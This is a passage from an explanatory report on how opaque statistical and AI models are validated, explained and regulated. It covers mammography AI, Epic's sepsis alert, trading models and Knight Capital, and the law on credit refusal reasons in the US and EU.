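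|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its goal but did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

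The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have harmed the women who had them. The increase held for invasive cancers, which are more dangerous than those that have not spread into surrounding tissue. As Sánchez notes, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also used one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

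Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported reading, according to Lund University. An expert panel, writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, took the results as confirmation that AI has a place in future screening. The case for adoption rests on a trial with a meaningful outcome and on radiologists keeping the final decision. Lång and colleagues say that leaving the decision to radiologists also helps to meet legal requirements. They call for hospitals to monitor the software in use, and they are storing the trial's mammograms to test updated versions against known outcomes.

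### The Epic sepsis alert

In 2018, Epic Systems, a US company that supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis. It updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score is high enough. Hospitals have good reason to want such a warning, since *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that mortality rises 4% for each hour treatment is delayed.

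Version 1 was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. It was far simpler than the neural network in the MASAI trial, but it was proprietary, so its opacity to outsiders came more from commercial secrecy than from complexity.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model covering 38,455 hospital stays. They measured its AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong's team found 0.63. The model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%.

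The share of alerts that are true depends on these two figures and on how common sepsis is. If $p$ is the proportion of stays that involve sepsis,

$$\text{share of true alerts}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}.$$

About 6.6% of the stays in Michigan involved sepsis. In 10,000 such stays, 660 patients would have sepsis and the model would alert doctors to 218 of them. It would also raise false alarms for 17% of the other 9,340 patients, or 1,588 people. Only 218 of the 1,806 alerts, or 12%, would be correct, and the model would miss 442 patients with sepsis.

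The same calculation for AI-supported mammography gives a better but still low result. About 80 women in 10,000 have a cancer that screening finds or that appears before the next round. Radiologists recall 64 of them, along with about 149 women who do not have cancer, so 30% of recalls are correct. A high share of false alarms therefore does not by itself make a tool unacceptable. But mammography screening recalls about 2% of women, whereas the sepsis model raised an alert in about 18% of hospital stays.

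Individual doctors could not easily have discovered how poor the model was. They would notice false alarms, but nothing would draw their attention to patients who triggered no alert. Sánchez observes that doctors see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge a model's accuracy across a population. Pilots are in a similar position with collision advisories, but their industry had tested its system extensively beforehand.

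In external validations of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, AUROCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A later review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, TechTarget reported.

One possible cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the score could rise after they had already recognised the problem. A doctor could have spotted this weakness from a list of the inputs, without knowing how the model weighted them.

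Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than version 1, and Epic allows hospitals to adjust it using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they found the score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

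| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed | AUROC | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its share of true alerts ranged from 7% to 14%. Version 2 was the more complex model, so its greater accuracy is consistent with London's argument, but Epic had also changed the inputs and introduced local training, so the improvement may not be due to complexity.

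The table also shows why a hospital cannot simply rely on another hospital's results. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were true than at Oregon, because sepsis was rarer among MetroHealth's patients.

These figures make the tool look better than it is in some respects. The study left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Doctors may also want to know whether a patient will develop sepsis soon, but only 2% to 4% of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. Staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one such case.

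By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1 despite its poor published results. Hospitals had adopted the alert even though it was opaque. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate version 2 locally and silence repeated alerts.

### What inspection revealed about a pneumonia model

Testing can miss a model's fault when the test data contain the same fault. The best-known medical example began in the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network performed best, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression.

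Researchers decided against using a neural network to predict deaths from pneumonia after examining a separate model, trained on the same data, whose rules people could read. That model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real because hospitals often sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than other patients. The neural network might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody had noticed.

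Accuracy figures would not reveal the danger. Suppose that 5 of every 100 asthma patients die when they receive intensive care, but 20 would die without it. A model that predicts 5 deaths is correct, and it will also be correct on test data from the same hospitals. But if a hospital uses that prediction to send asthma patients home, they lose the intensive care and 20 of every 100 die.

Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a model that people could inspect but that was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried. In simplified form, it calculates the probability of death $p$ from

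$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Each $f_i$ shows how one factor, such as age, changes the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ shows the combined effect of a pair of factors. Doctors can view each function as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Doctors could correct or remove the relevant terms without retraining the whole model.

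London argues instead that the model in this case correctly predicted who would die under normal hospital care, and that the mistake was using that prediction to decide who needed care. On this view, developers should have established which decisions their data could support and validated the model for those decisions.

That is a fair description of the error, but someone still had to notice it, and the researchers did so by reading a rule. A trial that sent "low-risk" patients home might also have revealed the problem, but only after some patients had died. Reading the rule worked here because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. They might not have questioned an equally misleading pattern in a less familiar factor.

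### Whether explanations protect doctors from mistakes

Caruana's model is interpretable by design. For opaque models, developers often offer post hoc explanations, such as a heat map of the parts of an X-ray that influenced the output. Boris Babic and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that regulators should not require these explanations, because they only approximate the tool, can differ for similar patients, and do little to make anyone accountable. They recommended that regulators focus on evidence that a tool is safe and effective, particularly from clinical trials.

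Hatherley and colleagues share many of these doubts, although they value interpretability. If software rates a breast scan as high-risk and highlights the features that influenced the rating, a doctor who disagrees learns what the software responded to but not why those features should count as evidence of cancer.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, concedes that post hoc explanations are approximations but argues that they can give users a working understanding of an opaque system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The last benefit is doubtful when an explanation misrepresents how the model works, because the doctor may then give a reason that had nothing to do with the output. Experiments can test the claim about accuracy.

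Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published one such experiment in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some clinicians saw heat maps with the AI's predictions and others did not. For some cases the researchers used deliberately biased models, one of which leaned towards pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

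| AI prediction | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

Explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that heat maps protect doctors from a bad model. Lists of factors or models that are interpretable by design might work better, but the experiment did not test them.

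Doctors' tendency to follow wrong advice is well documented. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary practice.

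A tool can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. Ten British screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers on their own, but only 39% with an AI system that had failed to flag them. Training may not solve the problem. In a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received erroneous suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

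Opacity may not be the main cause of such errors. The same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its advice is easy to check, as with a mark on a mammogram, and least when checking it takes as much work as making the diagnosis unaided. Researchers have not tested this directly, but it would help explain why radiologists can work well with an opaque image reader.

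How radiologists work with AI also varies within a single hospital. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied three departments of a large US hospital that used AI to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and assess children's bone age. In their 2022 paper, they reported that radiologists became less certain when a tool disagreed with them and gave no reasons. Radiologists in one department had developed ways to investigate disagreements and relate the AI's output to what they knew, and they regularly used its results in their final judgements. The other two departments had no such routine and left the results out.

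Those radiologists had to decide for themselves how much to trust an unexplained result. In the MASAI trial, by contrast, a protocol specified when to consult the software and how many readers each score required. Clear procedures may therefore provide some of the guidance that people expect from explanations.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check the basis of a recommendation helps to determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it applies the law in guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet four criteria:

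1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

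The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it uses. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and identify missing or unexpected data. The FDA applies the same standard to complex and proprietary software.

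This "basis" is broader than an explanation of how a model reached one output. Much of it is evidence of validation, which doctors can use to judge whether the software suits their patients. But disclosing that evidence is not always enough. In one of the FDA's examples, software uses the radiologist's report and other records to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, but it fails the test because doctors cannot tell which information it considered, whether the results apply to their patients or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

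Software that fails the test can still be legal, but it counts as a medical device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective, in some cases before the developer may sell it. Under US law, then, either doctors can check the recommendation themselves or the FDA can oversee the tool. European aviation regulators similarly propose less formal qualification for tools whose outputs people fully verify.

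AI that reads mammograms fails the first criterion because it analyses images, so it is a device no matter how well it explains its results. A sepsis alarm is also a device, even if it uses only information from the patient's record. The FDA thinks doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and it expects automation bias to be worse under time pressure.

The test assumes that doctors with enough time and the right information will use it to catch mistakes. Jabbour's results give some reason to doubt this, although heat maps convey much less than the FDA asks developers to disclose.

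Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software could qualify for the exclusion only if it offered a list of options. Critics said this forced developers to invent alternatives even when clinical guidelines pointed to one answer, according to *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Covington. In 2026, the FDA said it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

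The rule on urgent decisions stayed much the same. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved it from the third criterion to the fourth but did not define "time-critical". The examples give some indication of what the term covers. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can avoid device regulation, but the same software becomes a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

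## Trading models and credit decisions in finance

Financial firms use statistical models both to trade securities and to decide who gets a loan. The two kinds of model can use much the same mathematics. A trading model might estimate the chance that a share price rises in the next minute, and a credit model might estimate the chance that an applicant misses payments in the next two years. A trading firm may act on a model that nobody there can interpret. Lenders can use complex models too, but US and European law gives applicants they refuse a right to some explanation.

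### Testing a trading model on past prices

Before a firm risks money on a trading model, it usually runs a backtest. It feeds the model past market data in the order they arrived, records the trades the model would have made and works out the profit. If the model would have held $q_t$ shares at the end of day $t$, when the price was $p_t$, the next day's profit is

$$q_t\,(p_{t+1}-p_t)-k_t,$$

where $k_t$ is the cost of trading. Developers normally fit the model to one period and test it on a later one, so that it can't simply memorise the answers.

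Traders often summarise a trading model's performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A high ratio means the model earned a high return for the risk taken.

Backtests are prone to overfitting, in which a model captures accidents in the past data that will not recur. This can happen even with very simple models if developers try enough of them. Suppose a firm tests $N$ unrelated strategies on $T$ years of data and none of them has any real value. Their measured Sharpe ratios will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the best one will come out at roughly

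$$\frac{E_N}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $E_N$ is the expected largest value among $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 45 strategies $E_N$ is about 2.2, so with five years of data the best worthless strategy will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1, which many investors would find attractive. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues made this calculation in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) and warned against trying more than about 45 independent versions of a model on five years of data.

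Inspecting the winning model would not expose this problem, which depends on how many other models the firm discarded. Reserving some later data for a final test helps, but only if developers don't keep testing models on it until one passes.

### Judging a model by its profits

Once a model starts trading, the firm can calculate its profit or loss every day. Few professions get feedback on outcomes so quickly, but it can still take a long time to become informative. For a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of $S$, the average profit takes about $(2/S)^2$ years to stand two standard errors above zero, which is four years if the ratio is 1. A high-frequency strategy that makes thousands of small trades a day might have a ratio of 10 and need only about ten trading days.

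This calculation assumes that profits vary in a fairly regular way, but some strategies make small gains almost every day and occasionally lose a very large amount. For example, a strategy that earns $10,000 on an ordinary day but has a 1 in 400 chance each day of losing $5 million loses about $2,500 a day on average. Yet it has a 53% chance of getting through its first 250 trading days without a crash, and a 15% chance of getting through three years. After a first year without a crash, the firm would see a profit of $2.5 million and no losing days. Someone who understood that the strategy was in effect selling insurance against a crash would know to ask about losses that had not yet appeared in the record.

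Markets also change in response to the people trading in them. In August 2007, a number of US funds that used similar models to buy some shares and bet against others lost heavily within days, although the market as a whole moved little. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggested that one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, which pushed prices against the others and made them sell too. They inferred this from simulated strategies because the funds' records were private. If they were right, past profits were a poor guide to the danger, which came from how many other firms had adopted the same approach.

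### Limits on what a model can do

Backtests and profits can't rule out a large loss, so trading firms limit the damage any model can cause. A position limit caps how much the model may hold. Before orders reach the exchange, a pre-trade check blocks any that breach set limits on price, size or the firm's capital. A kill switch cancels outstanding orders and stops new ones. Staff can apply all of these controls without knowing why the model makes a given trade.

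In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have some of these controls. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that appear to be erroneous or duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. European rules on algorithmic trading require firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

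A kill switch protects a firm less than a position limit does, because someone or something has to notice the fault before triggering the switch, and afterwards the firm still owns whatever the model bought.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lacked adequate controls of this kind when one of its systems went wrong on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

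The system, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Reusing the flag would have been harmless if Knight had removed Power Peg from all eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work.

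When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete and kept sending more. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced over four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and a short position of about $3.15 billion in others. It lost more than $460 million.

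Several simple checks could have reduced the damage. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in, and no firm-wide capital limit that could automatically stop trading. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any control that would block orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight did have a price cap, but it didn't cover these orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

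SMARS was ordinary software that Knight's engineers could read, and it carried out orders instead of predicting prices, so the case is weak evidence about the risks of uninterpretable models. It is better evidence that an explanation may help little when there is no time to find it. Engineers looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

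From about 8:01 that morning, nearly an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and contained an accurate clue to the problem, an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not generally read such messages, and Knight had no procedure for acting on them.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case brought under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed software, limited its trading and responded to incidents. The order did not require Knight to explain individual trades.

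Knight bore most of the loss, but its trades also moved prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some investors got worse prices and others got better ones. The SEC's rule protects these investors by restraining brokers, but it doesn't give investors a right to know why an algorithm placed an order.

### Reasons for refusing credit

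An applicant for a loan has much stronger rights. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex or age. In 1976 Congress added a right to reasons for a refusal, to discourage discrimination and to help applicants see where their credit fell short or where the lender had made a mistake.

Regulation B implements the Act. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the official commentary, which requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered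 or scored".

If the age of a car was a main reason for refusing a loan, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

Lenders tolerate much opacity. Many US lenders buy credit scores from companies such as FICO, which keep their exact formulas secret. Each score comes with a few coded reasons, so a loan officer can give applicants the reasons they need without seeing how the score works.

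### Reading reasons off a scorecard

A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. The following invented card has four factors and a pass mark of 170. The applicant gets 120 points and is refused.

| Factor | Applicant | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of payments | 50 | 60 | 74 |
| Share of available credit in use | 20 | 45 | 38 |
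| Length of credit history | 15 | 35 | 24 |
| Recent applications for credit | 35 | 32 | 32 |
| **Total** | **120** | **172** | **168** |

To find the reasons, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for a comparison group. The commentary to Regulation B describes two acceptable groups, applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark and all applicants.

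Compared with those who just passed, the applicant lost the most points for using too much of the available credit (25) and for a short credit history (20). Compared with all applicants, the largest gaps are for payment record (24) and credit use (18). A lender that reported only two reasons could therefore mention missed payments or leave them out, depending on which comparison it chose.

So even a fully transparent model does not determine a unique set of reasons. But once the lender has chosen a comparison, it only has to calculate the gap between the applicant's points and the comparison's points on each factor. These gaps add up exactly to the difference in total score, and a regulator with the scorecard can check them.

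### Why complex models allow conflicting reasons

In a scorecard, 20 points lost for a short credit history are the same 20 points whatever else is in the application. A more complex model can treat a short history as harmless in one application and serious in another. Suppose that a model estimates the risk of default from three features, and the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 12%. These are its estimates for applicants who are otherwise typical:

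| Unfavourable features | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Heavy credit use | 5% |
| Short history | 5% |
| Many recent applications | 9% |
| Heavy credit use and short history | 16% |
| Heavy credit use and many recent applications | 10% |
| Short history and many recent applications | 10% |
| All three | 20% |

A lender refuses an applicant with all three features. One way to find the main reason is to add each feature separately to a typical applicant. Having many recent applications raises the risk by 5 percentage points, while each of the other two features raises it by only 1, so the lender would identify the recent applications as the main reason.

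Alternatively, the lender could start with the refused applicant and remove each feature separately. Removing either the heavy credit use or the short history lowers the risk to 10%, and the lender approves the loan. Removing the recent applications lowers it only to 16%, so by this method they matter least. An applicant who received the first explanation and stopped applying elsewhere would be refused again.

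A popular compromise uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Imagine adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change that each one makes:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[f(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-f(P_i^\pi)\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $\pi$ is one possible order of the features, $P_i^\pi$ is the set of features added before feature $i$, and $f$ is the estimated risk. Heavy credit use and short history each get about 5.7 percentage points, and recent applications get 4.7. These add up to the 16-point difference between the applicant and a typical one, but they don't show that only two of the features could have changed the decision by themselves.

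These methods conflict because they use the model's exact outputs to answer different questions, so a more faithful approximation would not remove the conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that common explanation methods also often disagreed about which features mattered most in real models, including one trained on credit data.

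The two comparisons in Regulation B's commentary suit models that add up points. The commentary also permits other methods that give substantially similar results, but it's hard to say what "substantially similar" means when a factor has no fixed number of points. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) recommends that lenders test whether an explanation technique is reliable in the setting where they use it. Such testing would catch unstable or inaccurate methods, but a lender would still have to decide which question an applicant most needs answered.

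### US guidance in late 2026

The duty to give specific reasons is still in force, but the federal government has withdrawn its most direct guidance on how the duty applies to complex models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had issued two circulars on the subject. The first, from 2022, rejected the excuse that a lender's technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The second, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), told lenders not to pick reasons from the bureau's sample forms unless they were accurate and specific.

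CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 documents together. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* says the withdrawal is not necessarily final, and NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the bureau did not dispute the content of any of the documents in its notice. Lenders with opaque models must still comply with the duty that the circulars interpreted, because Congress and Regulation B created it. But these lenders have less official help with doubtful cases, and applicants can no longer cite the circulars as the bureau's current position.

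The CFPB has also narrowed or removed three other protections in Regulation B. Civil rights and community groups sued over the changes in October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The bureau's original November 2025 proposal covered policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, statements that discourage people from applying, and special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It did not propose ending the duty to give reasons.

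Some states are adding their own requirements. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show people all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct errors. Seeing the data could help someone discover that the bank has confused them with another person. It would not tell them which items counted most, so the state requirement complements the federal duty to give reasons.

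### The European right to an explanation

European law approaches the problem through data protection, consumer credit and, more recently, the regulation of AI. Four provisions matter most for someone refused credit:

| Provision | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A general right not to be subject to such decisions; where a contract or consent permits one, human review and a chance to respond and contest it |
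| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The same decisions | Meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, Article 18 | Assessments of a consumer's creditworthiness that involve automated processing | Human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and a review of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including credit scoring, that significantly affect a person and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

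In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every decision (SCHUFA, C-634/21). SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had sent a bank a woman's low credit score, and the bank refused her a loan. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

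The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's final step counted, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank would not know how the bureau had calculated the score and the bureau would not have to tell her. Under the ruling, the test is therefore how much the practitioner relies on the tool, even when a person signs the final decision.

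In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, based on an automated assessment that her credit was insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The company could not refuse simply by claiming trade secrecy. It had to give the information it claimed was secret to a regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

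The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. That favours the second method in the invented example above, which would tell the applicant that lower credit use or a longer history would have changed the decision, and would not mislead her about recent applications. US law requires the principal reasons and does not favour either method.

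The Consumer Credit Directive's right applies even when a decision is only partly automated, and member states were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person has the final say, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It may therefore add less for consumer loans than it appears to.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's proposal for that delay covered the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets duties for them, but not the chapter containing Article 86. Under that wording, Article 86 keeps its original date, but it is doubtful whether applicants can use the right before the definition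 it depends on takes effect.

### How bank supervisors treat opaque models

Supervisors responsible for the safety of banks worry instead that a bad model may lose the bank money. From 2011, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7, under which they were to check whether a model was conceptually sound, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with what happened. The three main federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2.

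The new guidance keeps those three elements but is flexible about how banks assess a model's soundness. Examining the underlying theory may be important for some models, while measuring interpretability or comparing the model with alternatives may be more practical for others. A bank can therefore treat interpretability as one kind of evidence among several. A bank that buys a model from a company that keeps the code secret should still learn about the model's design and data and monitor its accuracy.

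The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine the model critically and have enough standing to get it changed. They usually work for or with the bank. They resemble an opposing party in court in some ways, but they do not stand to gain if the model is wrong, so their challenge is milder.

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it, though they still can for unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. In May 2026 the agencies were planning to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

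The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then issued a broader framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not set separate risk limits for it. The framework is not binding, but *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that banks typically follow such guidance closely.

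When classifying a use of AI, banks may consider its explainability, the consequences of a mistake, and whether those consequences can be reversed. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework leaves banks' legal duties unchanged and that the OCC acknowledges opacity can make an outcome harder to explain.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the OCC's framework does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants applicants to be guaranteed an explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and it wants lending models to be independently audited, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons for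 refusals, so the framework did not need to create that right. The criticism is stronger as a complaint about supervision, because applicants cannot easily tell whether the reasons in a refusal letter are accurate, and an examiner could check.

International officials have also considered accepting less explainability in return for better performance. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, that post hoc explanations can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading, so requiring banks to produce them may give false comfort. They suggest that supervisors could allow complex models that perform better, provided banks assess the risks and add safeguards. If banks use these models to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict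 the models to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the capital figure.

Officials concerned with a bank's losses may accept evidence that a credit model performs well in place of a full understanding of it, but the law protecting applicants still requires the bank to give reasons for each refusal. This suggests that the demand for reasons in lending comes largely from applicants' rights, and much less from doubts about whether the model works.

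Weak outcome feedback may still contribute. A trading firm can look up roughly what a rejected trade would have earned, because the market price is public. Lenders never see how refused applicants would have repaid, which is another case of selective labels. A model that wrongly refuses thousands of reliable borrowers could have an excellent record on the loans it approves. If one of those borrowers learns that the lender refused them over someone else's debt, they can expose an error that no repayment record would reveal.

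## Forensic software, risk scores and document review in law

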